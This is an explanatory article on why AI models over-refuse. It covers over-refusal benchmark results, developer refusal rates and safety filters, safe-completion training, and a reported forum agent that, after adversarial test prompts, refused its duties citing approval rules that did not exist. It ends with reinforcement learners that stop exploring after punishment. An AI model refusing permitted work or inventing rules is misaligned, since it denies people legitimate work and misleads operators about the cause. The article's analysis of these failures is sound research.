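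The table shows some of the results on OR-Bench.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Llama 2 7B | 10.38% | 0.00% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.88% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.32% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.26% | 4.36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
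| Mistral 7B | 0.04% | 13.79% |

False refusal rates ranged from 0% to 8.87% on BOLD and from 0.64% to 50.04% on ToxiGen. A second judge from a different model family gave almost the same false refusal rates (a correlation of 0.99) but often differed on which answers were unsafe (0.36).

The published XSTest rates, from 0% to 11.11%, are probably too low. Each is a multiple of 1/450, which suggests Al Hasan and Biswas divided the number of refused safe questions by all 450 questions, including the 200 unsafe ones. Dividing by the 250 safe questions instead raises the rate for Llama 3 8B from 4.2% to 7.6%, and the highest rate, for the European model Teuken, from 11.1% to 20%.

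The two large studies seem to disagree about whether models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones. Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two refusal rates across 32 models, so the safer models were nearly always more overcautious. Al Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.03 between refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones unsafely, and concluded that the two faults are independent.

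The results disagree partly because the audit rates a model that replies to a harmful request without giving dangerous help as highly as one that refuses, whereas the OR-Bench comparison counted only refusals. Airavata also strongly affects the audit's result, because it refused far more harmless requests than any other model and still gave many unsafe answers. Among the other 21 models listed, those that refused more harmless requests tended to give fewer unsafe answers (a correlation of about −0.38), but with so few models this could be due to chance.

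These models probably showed a loose tradeoff between the two measures, though Qwen2.5 72B did well on both and Airavata did badly on both.

The audit also found the pattern that Dixon and colleagues had found in comment filters. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of the harmless ToxiGen statements overall, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Llama 3 8B declined to respond to a user who said they were proud to be Jewish. Because the same models protected disabled people less well, Al Hasan and Biswas suspect that safety training focused on attacks against prominent groups, but they acknowledge that they can't verify this from the models' behaviour.

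### Twenty questions in one scenario

Single questions leave out the context that often makes a request harmless. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 scenarios with 20 prompts each for *Beyond Over-Refusal*. In one, a user learning German wants sentences translated, and the first sentence asks how to buy weapons on the dark web. People labelled the replies using roughly the same rules as XSTest.

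DeepSeek-R1, the best of the four models, fully complied with 70% of the first five prompts in each scenario but only 56% of all twenty, which means about 51% of the last fifteen. Qwen2-VL, a text-and-image model, fell from just under 40% to 27%. The researchers suggest that small departures from the expected replies add up and push the conversation off course.

The fall in compliance reflects both overcaution and context lost through the test procedure. Each model received the description of the scenario only with the first prompt. After that, it received the newest prompt and up to four of its own recent replies. Without the instruction to translate, a model may be left with only a question about buying illegal weapons, which is reasonable to refuse.

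Yuan, Nie and colleagues also wrote 340 safe prompts without scenarios. The share refused fully or partly was 3.9% for DeepSeek-R1, 5.4% for Llama 3.3, 21.1% for DeepSeek-Coder and 27.4% for Qwen2-VL. (They also give 57.2% for Qwen2-VL, but that doesn't fit their results by type of prompt.) In a separate experiment, a language model first reworded each prompt to avoid the words most likely to trigger a refusal. Llama 3.1 8B then answered 98.7% of the safe prompts, up from 91.6%, so most of its false refusals evidently depended on wording. Its compliance with unsafe prompts rose only from 68.5% to 70.0%.

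### Published rates and ordinary traffic

Developers publish much lower rates for current models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and this test left out the separate classifiers that screen conversations in actual use.

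| Model | Refused without a system prompt | Refused on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The consumer site's system prompt raised false refusals for every model. It also raised Fable 5.1's share of harmless replies to harmful requests from 94.67% to 99.53%. As with Llama 2, the instructions made the same trained model more cautious. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

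These rates are not comparable with those from OR-Bench's hard set, because Cui and colleagues built that set from requests that several models had refused. Llama 3 8B refused 69.3% of the hard set but only 11.1% of the full set in the 2026 audit. Cui and colleagues recommend the full set as the better guide to normal use, though it too consists of requests written to provoke refusals.

Harmless requests as difficult as those in the hard set are a small minority of ordinary traffic. If they made up one in 200 harmless requests, and a model refused 69% of them and no others, its overall rate of false refusal would be about 0.35%. The same model could look severely overcautious on a test of difficult requests and nearly perfect on a test of ordinary ones. A low overall rate can also hide a high rate for people such as toxicologists and security engineers, whose work constantly involves alarming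 subjects.

Separate classifiers make the gap wider for those people. When they flag a request to Fable 5, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In a statement quoted by Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. Outside testers got very different figures because they asked different questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of a broad mix of tasks, while Vals AI, another testing company, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. None of these figures is a rate of false refusal, since some of the requests may have been blocked correctly.

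Anthropic has since loosened the filters. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% but kept blocking areas such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters block defensive work less than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's do. The developer paddo (2026) writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that these filters lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by 5.1 points, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

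These rates do not show whether skewed training data caused the refusals. Developers seldom publish the proportions of harmful and harmless examples they train on, and Anthropic describes its training data only as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic data. A false refusal could come from the model's training, the system prompt or a filter. Researchers can separate the effects of the system prompt and filter by testing the model with and without them. To trace the remaining refusals to the training data, they would have to retrain the model on a different mixture, as researchers have done with small models.

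### Judging the answer instead of the request

Part of the problem comes from making a model choose between answering and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its training to avoid this choice. In the paper's example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full details in response to a neutrally worded technical question about igniting a firework compound from a distance, but refused a blunter version that asked for the same information. It had learned to judge the request's apparent intent, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the answer would be.

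Both the old and the new method first train the model on examples that reason about a written safety policy. Under the old method, the model decided whether to comply or refuse. Under the new one, it can answer fully, give general guidance without operational details, or decline with an explanation and alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores its replies. The old reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused. The new reward is

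> reward = helpfulness × safety

where both scores lie between 0 and 1. A reply can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. Some invented scores for the firework question show the effect.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical details | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| No figures, but pointers to safety standards and data sheets | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
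| Mostly general answer with one borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

A bare refusal scores low even when it is perfectly safe, so training favors better responses. The last row shows a possible weakness, since a more helpful answer can offset a minor policy violation.

To isolate the effect of the new method, OpenAI trained two models that were identical except that only one used it, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new method made replies safer when the user's intent was unclear, and about equally safe otherwise. Helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose slightly for harmless and unclear requests and by more than a point for malicious ones. Replies to malicious requests about illegal activity became slightly less safe, which is consistent with the weakness in the reward, though the researchers judge that the additional failures were probably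 less severe.

In blind comparisons, people rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, against 87% of the old one's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%. GPT-5, the first released model trained this way, beat o3 by similar margins, but those two models also differ in many other ways. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

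The gains are in helpfulness, and a model can become more helpful without refusing less often. Under XSTest's rules, a reply that offers only alternatives is a full refusal, but the same reply can score 3 out of 4 on OpenAI's scale. Refusal rates for models trained the old way and the new way therefore need careful comparison, because a bare apology and a page of useful advice can both count as refusals.

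*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to give reasons and safer alternatives. Its own method steers replies towards explanations and constructive suggestions, which makes false refusals less frustrating. It doesn't change which requests the model refuses, so it doesn't make false refusals less common.

### When a false refusal is worth its price

Developers defend some false refusals as necessary to prevent severe misuse. Anthropic says it chose "a wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters because the model is more capable, and accepts that the filters will block some harmless work. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company also said that telling users when a safeguard has acted makes the safeguard easier to evade, and that keeping it robust will mean more false positives until the classifiers improve.

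The threshold formula shows when this defence works. Suppose that blocking a biologist's harmless question costs £10 in lost time, and that a catastrophe would cost £100 billion. If answering a malicious question has a one in ten million chance of causing the catastrophe, the expected cost of a miss is £10,000. The threshold is then 10 ÷ 10,010, or about 0.1%. If one biology question in 10,000 is malicious, the average question is well below the threshold, so blocking them all would be overcautious. The filter should block only questions at least ten times as likely as average to be malicious.

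If the chance of catastrophe is one in 100,000, the expected cost of a miss rises to £1 million and the threshold falls to 0.001%, so even an average biology question is too risky to answer. The case for blocking nearly every biology question therefore depends on how much an answer would help an attacker, not just on how severe the worst outcome would be.

More caution is also justified when false alarms cost less. If a weaker model can answer most blocked questions adequately, the cost of a false alarm might fall from £10 to £1. With a miss costing £10,000, the threshold would then be about 0.01%, the same as the share of questions that are malicious. So passing biology questions to a weaker model can be reasonable where refusing to answer them would not be.

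The defence doesn't apply to refusals to explain how to kill a Python process, because those refusals prevent no severe misuse. It also holds only if refusing more often makes a model safer, and Airavata's results show that this isn't always true.

A false refusal may do serious harm when someone urgently needs help, so the threshold for refusing should be higher in those cases. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless test questions about suicide and self-harm when it had no system prompt, and 0.45% of them on claude.ai. Because these were test questions, the results don't show how often people in danger went without help or how much harm refusals did.

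## An AI agent that refused its own duties after adversarial tests

A system prompt can make a trained model refuse more often, and so can the messages the model receives while it works. In March 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that publishes security guidance, described an AI *agent* that stopped doing its job after a security test. An agent is a language model that can use tools to take actions, such as publishing a post.

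An AI agent had posted to a forum for weeks. Then, over about two hours, it received 18 adversarial test prompts (messages meant to provoke unsafe behaviour) through the same channel as its normal instructions. Afterwards it refused to post, citing approval rules that did not exist. Seeing its earlier work brought it back to normal, but it refused again about five hours later.

The Alliance claims that the effect lasted beyond the conversation that contained the tests. The case involves one agent and no control group, so the main evidence that the tests caused the refusals is that the refusals came afterward.

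### How a history of attacks could cause a refusal

The prompts almost certainly left the model's parameters unchanged, because ordinary use doesn't train a model. This distinguishes the agent from models that learned to over-refuse through fine-tuning. A language model keeps no memory of its own between replies, so the agent's software sends it the stored conversation with each new message. The model bases its reply on all of that text, called its *context*. Earlier messages therefore act as evidence about the situation and what is likely to come next.

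An old formula for estimating a chance from a short record, Laplace's rule of succession, gives a rough idea of the effect:

> chance that the next message is an attack = (attacks so far + 1) ÷ (messages so far + 2)

If the context contains only the 18 tests, the estimate is 19 ÷ 20, or 95%. If it also contains 200 ordinary instructions from the weeks before, the estimate is 19 ÷ 220, or about 9%. A language model doesn't apply this formula, but the calculation shows how much the estimate can depend on which messages are still in the context. Agent software often shortens or summarises old messages to save space, so weeks of routine work may have dropped out while two hours of attacks remained. The context would then resemble a training set in which attacks are overrepresented. This would also explain the recovery, since the agent's earlier work put ordinary examples back into it.

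The agent's own replies could have had a similar effect. If it turned down the tests, its context contained a series of its own refusals, and a model that continues text consistently may add another. The invented approval rules fit this explanation quite well, because another refusal needs a reason and the model can easily write a plausible one.

*TRACE* (2026) includes a defensive system prompt that tells the model to review the whole conversation before each reply and check whether the user has repackaged a request it already refused. Reviewing the history makes sense because attackers can spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. The prompt also tells the model not to over-refuse when the conversation is harmless.

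The agent's first refusal may not have been overcautious. The attacks and the real instructions came through the same channel, so the agent had no reliable way to tell them apart. If publishing an attacker's text is 20 times as bad as delaying a post, stopping is the better choice when the chance of an attack is above 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. Even the lower estimate of 9% would justify a pause to check. It would not justify citing rules that did not exist, which could send the operator looking for the wrong problem.

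### Refusals that follow refusals

Controlled experiments confirm that a refusal in the context can make the next one more likely. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) put real questions from a computer security forum to eight models. Before some questions, they inserted a forged history in which the assistant had already refused, or accepted, the same request twice. On 50 ambiguous questions, whose answers could help either attackers or defenders, the models complied 75.3% of the time when asked directly, 57.8% after the forged refusals and 81.0% after the forged acceptances. Because the models had not made the earlier decisions, the text alone changed their behaviour.

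The models still answered 397 of 400 clearly harmless questions after the forged refusals. A forum post is usually harmless too, so two refusals would probably not have stopped the agent. But eighteen hostile messages may have a stronger effect, and the models in this experiment only answered questions, while the agent had to publish something.

In another test, Yang and colleagues added a dialogue before the final request. The dialogue explained the task, assessed whether it was feasible and produced a limited demonstration. Although it contained no attack, compliance with harmless questions fell from 199 out of 200 to 180. Across all the questions in this test, 57 of the 105 replies that changed from compliance to refusal referred to the earlier conversation, compared with 14 of the 298 that stayed compliant.

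The effect of a refusal also depends on the model. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) asked nine models for negative opinions about types of institution, for example by asking which type deserved a particular criticism. An earlier refusal on an unrelated subject significantly lowered compliance in five models but raised it in two, by 16.8 percentage points in Claude Opus 5 and 10.7 in Opus 4.5. The largest reported fall, 30.5 points for Haiku 4.5, can't be right, because that model complied only 29.8% of the time when asked directly. The same 18 prompts might therefore make one agent more cautious and another less so.

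Jordan also found that starting with a harmless factual question lowered compliance in all nine models, by an average of 17.8 points. Comparing an attacked agent with one that has an empty history would be misleading, because ordinary conversation can also make a model refuse more.

In *The Violation State*, DeVilling (2026) ran 40 conversations with ChatGPT by hand on the GPT-5.1 web interface. Thirty of them began with a watermarked photograph of a room and a request to remove the white text. ChatGPT refused, and then refused to create a new picture of the room. DeVilling next asked for four harmless images in each of these conversations, including a coffee cup and an abstract pattern, and ChatGPT refused 116 of the 120 requests. The other ten conversations began with the same four requests, and ChatGPT refused none of the 40. Only starting a new chat reliably ended the refusals.

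This resembles the forum agent's behaviour, but the cause may be narrower. ChatGPT wrote a mortgage calculator in every conversation, so whatever blocked the images did not affect text. Unlike the control conversations, the others included an uploaded photograph, and the image system may have kept treating each new request as an edit of it. DeVilling reports that the effect did not weaken over about nine minutes, but that analysis sorts all 120 requests by time even though the first 20 conversations lack systematic timing data.

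Other experiments found little or no extra caution. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), an agent analysed software flaws, demonstrated them and then exploited them. There were 44 refusals when each phase began with an empty context and 41 when the agent kept its earlier work. The model's own refusals rose from one to six, but the provider's filter blocked fewer requests. This was a single run on 50 tasks, so the difference could be chance.

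*In-Context Defense in Computer Agents* (2025) put examples of attacks into an agent's context to teach it what to avoid. On tasks involving pop-up windows, the agent's success rate when it was not under attack rose by 13.8%, so attacks in the context don't always make an agent overcautious. The examples were meant to help the agent tell a deceptive window from a legitimate one, whereas the forum agent received its attacks as instructions.

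### Traumatic stories and an anxiety questionnaire

In a better-known line of research, researchers give language models distressing text and measure what they call anxiety. *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025) used a questionnaire designed for people, with 20 statements such as "I am tense". GPT-4 rated how well each statement described its current state from 1 to 4, for a total between 20 and 80. In people, a total of 37 or less counts as no or low anxiety, and 45 or more counts as high.

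The researchers then placed a first-person account of a traumatic event, about 300 words long, before each statement. In a third condition, they added a relaxation exercise of similar length after the account. They used five accounts and five exercises, and the last column gives the average over the exercises.

| Traumatic account | Score after the account | Score after the account and an exercise |
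|---|---|---|
| Road accident | 61.6 | 40.2 |
| Ambush | 65.0 | 41.8 |
| Natural disaster | 71.4 | 43.6 |
| Attack by a stranger | 63.6 | 39.2 |
| Military trauma | 77.2 | 61.6 |
| Average | 67.8 | 45.3 |

The score was 30.8 without any account. The published average after the exercises is 44.4, but the 25 individual scores average 45.3, because the published mean for one exercise is too low. Neutral text raised the score less than any traumatic account did, so the content made a difference, not just the extra words.

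A model asked how tense it is after reading a first-person story about an ambush can give a high rating simply because that answer fits the story. The rating doesn't show whether the model would refuse more harmless requests, raise more false alarms or choose a different action. To measure overcaution, researchers would have to give the model tasks with known right answers after each kind of text and count the needless refusals.

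Ben-Zion and colleagues say they use "anxiety" as a metaphor and leave the effect on tasks such as medical decisions to later work. They cite an earlier study, *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023), as evidence that emotional prompts can alter behaviour and worsen biases, but bias is not the same as caution. The University of Zurich, where several of the researchers work, also called the effect on performance in practice an open question.

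The experiment also did not test whether the change in score would last. The researchers sent each of the 20 statements to GPT-4 separately and included the traumatic account every time. The model carried nothing over between statements, so the score would have returned to its starting level as soon as they left the account out.

### Did the effect outlast the conversation?

If the forum agent's parameters did not change, the tests could affect a later reply only through something they left behind, such as stored messages or notes. The agent's software may have reloaded the old context after the five-hour gap, so the gap doesn't show that the agent was working in a new one.

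OpenClaw is a program for running such agents. According to its *Session Management*, all direct messages go into one session by default, and the program stores the transcript on disk. A new session begins with the first message after 4 a.m. on the host computer's clock, or when the user asks for one. An agent on such a system could be idle for five hours and then resume with all 18 attacks still in its context, unless a reset occurred during the gap, which would depend on the host's time zone and settings.

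A reset might not have removed the effect. According to OpenClaw's *Memory*, the agent keeps a daily log and reads the entries for today and yesterday at the start of each session. If the forum agent had written in a similar log that posts need approval, its next session would have started with an invented rule that looked like a real one. The effect would have carried over, but through a file that the operator could find and delete.

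Stored text could also explain why the recovery did not last. OpenClaw removes old tool results from the context before it calls the model. If an agent used a tool to open its earlier posts, those posts might drop out of the context within hours while the hostile messages remained.

The second refusal may have come from a different model. OpenClaw lets an operator assign scheduled check-ins to a separate model from the one that handles chat, or run each check-in in a fresh session. It matters which model produced each reply because Jordan found that models react to earlier refusals in opposite ways.

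A software change is another possible cause. In early March 2026, OpenClaw (2026) restricted new installations to messaging tools by default. CoClaw's troubleshooting guide, *OpenClaw only chats and won't use tools after update* (2026), describes agents that still chatted but no longer read files or ran commands. This change probably doesn't explain the forum agent's refusals, because the agent had been working for weeks and seeing its old posts would not have restored a missing tool. But an update to the model or its filters could have coincided with the tests. The operator's logs should record which model answered, what text it received and which tools it had.

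### A controlled version of the test

The best experiment would start from a copy of the agent as it was just before the tests, with the same model, settings, messages and notes. Researchers would make many copies and randomly assign each to one of these histories:

- the 18 adversarial prompts, sent as instructions
- 18 ordinary instructions of the same length
- 18 harmless messages that use the same alarming words
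- no new messages

Ordinary instructions are needed because any earlier exchange may affect refusals, as Jordan found, and so may the amount of text. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tests the effect of length by padding an agent's context with random text and measuring refusals on harmless and harmful tasks. The messages with alarming words are needed because vocabulary alone can affect refusals. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, a study of requests from a student cyber-defence competition, models refused legitimate requests containing security terms 2.72 times as often as equivalent neutral ones.

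Every copy would then receive the same posting tasks, and judges who don't know each copy's history would record whether it did them. *AgentLSD* (2026), which plants traps in the environments of security agents, counts a task only if the model can solve it without the traps, so that a failure doesn't just reflect a hard task. The same rule would be useful here. The tasks should also include a few posts that the agent ought to refuse. An agent that refuses more of both kinds has become more cautious, while one that refuses only the bad posts more often has become better at telling the two apart.

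Twenty copies of the agent per history would be enough to detect a large effect. If 10 of the 20 attacked copies refused a harmless post and only 1 of the 20 with ordinary instructions did, chance alone would produce a gap that large about three times in a thousand.

To test whether the effect lasts, the researchers would wait five hours and divide the attacked copies into four groups. One would keep both the conversation and the notes, one only the conversation, one only the notes, and one neither. Refusals in the group with only the notes would mean the notes can carry the effect into a new conversation. If the group with neither still refused more often than copies with an ordinary history, something outside the agent's files must be responsible, such as a flag the model's provider had put on the account.

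Explaining the recovery also requires a comparison. Some of the refusing copies would see their earlier posts, while others would receive the request again with its harmless purpose made clearer. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) simulates this kind of follow-up with a language model playing the user. If both groups went back to work equally often, the earlier posts would have had no special effect, and the operator could have restored the agent just by explaining the request.

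## Reinforcement learners that stop trying after punishment

The forum agent's caution probably came from text in its context, so an operator could remove it by clearing that text. Caution is harder to remove from a system that learns while it acts, because the caution also limits what the system can learn next.

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent (a program that chooses actions) learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, with negative rewards serving as punishments. The agent estimates each action's *value*, the total reward likely to follow it. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, then adjusts that estimate to fit the result. The agent's choices produce its training data, so they can bias what it learns.

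### The hot stove effect

A learner that overrates an option keeps trying it and corrects the mistake, but one that underrates an option stops trying it, so the mistake remains. The factory system did this when it halted at every sign of vibration. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this bias the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

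Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between a safe option that always gives a reward of 0 and a risky one that gives +3 or −1 with equal probability. The risky option is better, with an average reward of +1. The learner must first try the risky option one, two or three times. After that, it chooses the risky option unless that option's average reward so far is below zero.

| Forced tries | Average below zero after the forced tries | Gives up the risky option sooner or later |
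|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | about 54% |
| 2 | 1/4 | about 33% |
| 3 | 1/8 | about 25% |

After two or three tries, the average is negative only if every try paid −1. The last column is higher because a learner that starts well can still have a losing streak. To calculate it, let q be the chance that the learner's running total ever falls by 1. Either the next try pays −1, or it pays +3 and the total must then fall by 4, so

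> q = ½ + ½ × q⁴

which gives q ≈ 0.544. Each learner that gives up does so permanently, and forgoes an average of 1 per choice from then on.

Occasional random tries prevent this. If a learner takes the risky option at random on one choice in twenty, and its only try so far returned −1, it will wait about 20 choices for another. That try has an even chance of returning +3, which would raise the average to +1 and bring the learner back to the option. Some learners need several tries, and the average recovery takes about 48 choices. However, the learner also keeps trying a truly bad option on one choice in twenty. Denrell and March describe a similar tradeoff in which learning more slowly or less precisely also weakens the bias but makes learners stay longer with poor options.

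A learner can develop this bias without avoiding an option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives the example of an option whose payoffs vary around an average of zero. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first two results average above zero, but only once more if they don't. About 59% of learners end up with a negative average, because ten more results dilute a lucky start much more than one more result dilutes an unlucky start. Denrell proves that the average estimate is too low for any distribution of payoffs if better early results always lead to more tries. The bias disappears in the long run if the learner keeps trying the option.

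Learning from experience can also make a learner reckless. Denrell's *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) shows that this can happen when an option's payoffs are negatively skewed, with occasional results far below the average. Driving too close to the car in front is an example, since most such trips end well. The hot stove effect therefore makes overcaution most likely where early experience contains many failures, as when a designer starts an agent in unusually dangerous situations.

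### When giving up is reasonable

As in Meacham and Bergstrom's model of animals, even an optimal learner can make these errors. Denrell simulated learners that use Bayes' rule and know in advance that good and bad options are equally common. Their estimates were right on average, but between 53% and 58% of the learners ended up believing their option was bad. These learners had less data, so their negative estimates were less extreme and balanced out the more confident positive ones. *Rational Learning and Information Sampling* (2011) proves that systematic errors can remain even when learners process their information perfectly and know how their choices shaped it.

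How soon a learner should give up depends on how many choices remain. Suppose the risky option is equally likely to be the good one above or a dud that always pays −1. A single +3 proves that it is good. After k failures in a row, the chance that it is good is 1 ÷ (1 + 2^k), and another try is worthwhile only if

> choices remaining > 2^(k+1) − 1

A learner with ten choices ahead should give up on an option after three failures, and will abandon one good option in eight. With a thousand choices ahead, it should give up after nine failures, and will abandon one good option in 512. An agent with thousands of choices ahead that gives up after one failure is overcautious if each failure does as little harm as in this example.

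Giving up also makes sense when actions have no reliable effect. *Internality and the internalisation of failure* notes that an uncontrollable environment isn't worth exploring, because a learner can't count on being able to use what it finds. In *Evolutionary Recurrent Decision Model in Developing Adaptive and Maladaptive Behaviors* (2026), simulated agents became inactive under adversity when they predicted that every available action would exceed their tolerance for risk. The paper interprets this as a rational response to overwhelming danger. That holds only if the predictions are correct, and the agents stop testing them once they become inactive.

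### People who avoid friendly bees

*The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) showed that people also get stuck in stable false beliefs, which it calls *learning traps*. FORRT's record of attempts to repeat the study, also titled *The limits of learning*, lists two successes and one mixed result. *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024) used the task from the 2018 study to test how people might escape these traps.

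Participants saw cartoon bees and chose whether to approach each one. Approaching a friendly bee earned 1 point and approaching a dangerous one lost 5, while participants who avoided a bee didn't learn which kind it was. Of the 16 bees, only the 4 that had both of two features, such as spots and antennae, were dangerous. About half of the participants learned to avoid every bee with one of the features. This kept them from being stung, but they also avoided four friendly bees.

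In each of the last two experiments, 19 trapped people had another 64 trials on their own, and none found the correct rule. Others watched the choices, but not the results, of a computer-controlled partner that followed the correct rule. About a third of them adopted the rule, and 80% did when they also received a written description of it. A later paper, *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2025), again found that most trapped people stayed trapped after watching such a partner.

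Liquin and Gopnik (2022) report in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* that, on a similar task, children explored more than adults and learned more about which choices were safe, although learners who explore more can lose more points.

Missing information explains only part of people's reluctance to return to an option that has improved. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* compared people whose neglected option improved over time with people whose option got worse. When they saw only the results of their own choices, people picked the better option 44% of the time after an improvement and 67% after a decline. When they also saw what the other option would have paid, the figures were 52% and 64%. The gap shrank by about half, but people were still slower to return to an option that had improved than to leave one that had worsened.

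### Learned helplessness in animals and language models

In a 1967 experiment, pairs of dogs received the same electric shocks, but only one dog in each pair could end them by pressing a panel. Most of the dogs without control later failed to escape shocks that they could have avoided by jumping over a low barrier. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier called this *learned helplessness*. *From helplessness to controllability* explains their original idea that the dogs without control had learned that their actions did not affect the chance of a shock stopping. Maier and Seligman have since reversed part of this account, and now hold that passivity is the default response to such shocks and that the dogs with control learned to overcome it.

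In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) adapted this experiment to copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair played a text game and received the same rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its answers. That copy later learned a new task faster. The other learned about as fast as copies that had received no rewards, so rewards outside its control did little to slow its learning.

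This supports the idea that control helps later learning, but it is weaker evidence about punishment. The rewards were never negative, and the only penalty was a small deduction for one kind of answer, which the copies without control learned to avoid. Training also lasted only 64 updates.

### The Agency Circuit

In *The Agency Circuit*, Shahid (2026) applies the idea of learned helplessness to reinforcement learners that get stuck. She defines a *trap environment* as one containing a group of states where no action brings a positive reward for a sustained period, even though a large reward may be reachable from them.

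Her test is a grid of 20 by 20 squares in which the agent can move up, down, left or right. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, and penalties of 0.01 for an ordinary step, 1 for walking into a wall and 0.1 for each action in a five-by-five zone at the centre. An episode lasts at most 500 steps.

After each step, the agent moves the value of its action towards the reward it received plus 0.99 times the best value available in the next square. If it never finds the way out, each action in the trap appears to lead only to more punishment, and the values sink towards

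> −0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = −10

The true value of leaving may be much higher. The agent can walk out from the centre of the trap in three moves, and if the goal is another 20 moves away, leaving is worth about +7.6. A diagram in the paper gives the trap penalty as 2 instead of 0.1. With that penalty, the learned values would sink towards −200, but leaving would still be worth about +1.9.

An agent gets stuck when its value estimates don't show which move leads to the goal. Low values alone don't cause this, because if the values of all four moves fall by the same amount, their order stays the same and the agent makes the same choice. Shahid describes the outcome as paralysis, but the agents in her examples walk in repetitive loops, and the grid has no action for standing still.

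A common remedy for poor exploration is a curiosity reward, which gives the agent extra reward when it wrongly predicts the next state. In this trap, each action has the same effect every time, so the agent soon learns to predict it. The curiosity reward then falls to zero while the punishment continues.

Shahid's remedy is a module that monitors the agent. One network reads the last 50 steps and estimates helplessness on a scale from 0 to 1, having learned to predict punishment over the next 20 steps. The module also tracks a control value between 0 and 1 and calculates

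> effective helplessness = helplessness × (1 − control)

It intervenes if effective helplessness exceeds 0.8, the agent is in the trap, and at least ten steps have passed since the last intervention. It then makes one of the four ordinary moves at random and raises the control value towards 1. After that, the control value shrinks by 0.5% per step.

Over ten runs, an ordinary agent and one with a curiosity reward both reached the goal in close to 0% of episodes. Once in the trap, they stayed for nearly the whole episode. The agent with the module learned to reach the goal consistently and left the trap much sooner. Shahid calls this agent's success rate "high" but shows its success rate and escape time only in graphs.

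The comparison favours the module because Shahid gives it the trap's exact location, while the other agents have to learn it. A fairer baseline would be an ordinary agent that makes a random move after spending some fixed time in the zone. She also didn't test the agents on the same grid without the punishment, so the ordinary agent may have failed partly because the goal was hard to find.

It is also unclear why the module works. The ordinary agent already makes at least one move in ten at random, or about 50 in a full episode. If an intervention raises the control value to 1, effective helplessness can't exceed 0.8 again for about 320 steps, so the module would add only one or two random moves per episode. It might intervene more often early in training, when the control value may rise less. But lowering the helplessness score can't directly change the agent's behavior, because the ordinary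 policy doesn't use that score to choose moves.

Shahid then tested the trained agents, without further learning, on two new traps. In one, 90% of moves failed. In the other, any action sent the agent back to the start. The agent with the module again had a high success rate and the others never succeeded, which she takes as evidence of a general skill at escaping. Success on the second trap can't be evidence of this, because the module's own moves would also send the agent back to the start, so the agent could reach the goal only by going around the trap.

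### Why more data may not help

Collecting more data with the same cautious policy doesn't fill the gap in the data. If the learner in the earlier example tries the risky option once, gets a reward of −1, and then chooses the safe option a million times, it still has only one record of the risky option. Its predictions also look excellent when an engineer checks them against the log, because it predicts a reward of 0 for the safe option and always gets 0.

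Data from other learners can help. Half of the learners that try the risky option once get +3, so the average over all their tries is close to the true average of +1. But if a company copies one machine's cautious policy to a whole fleet, every machine avoids the same option and their combined logs still lack data on it.

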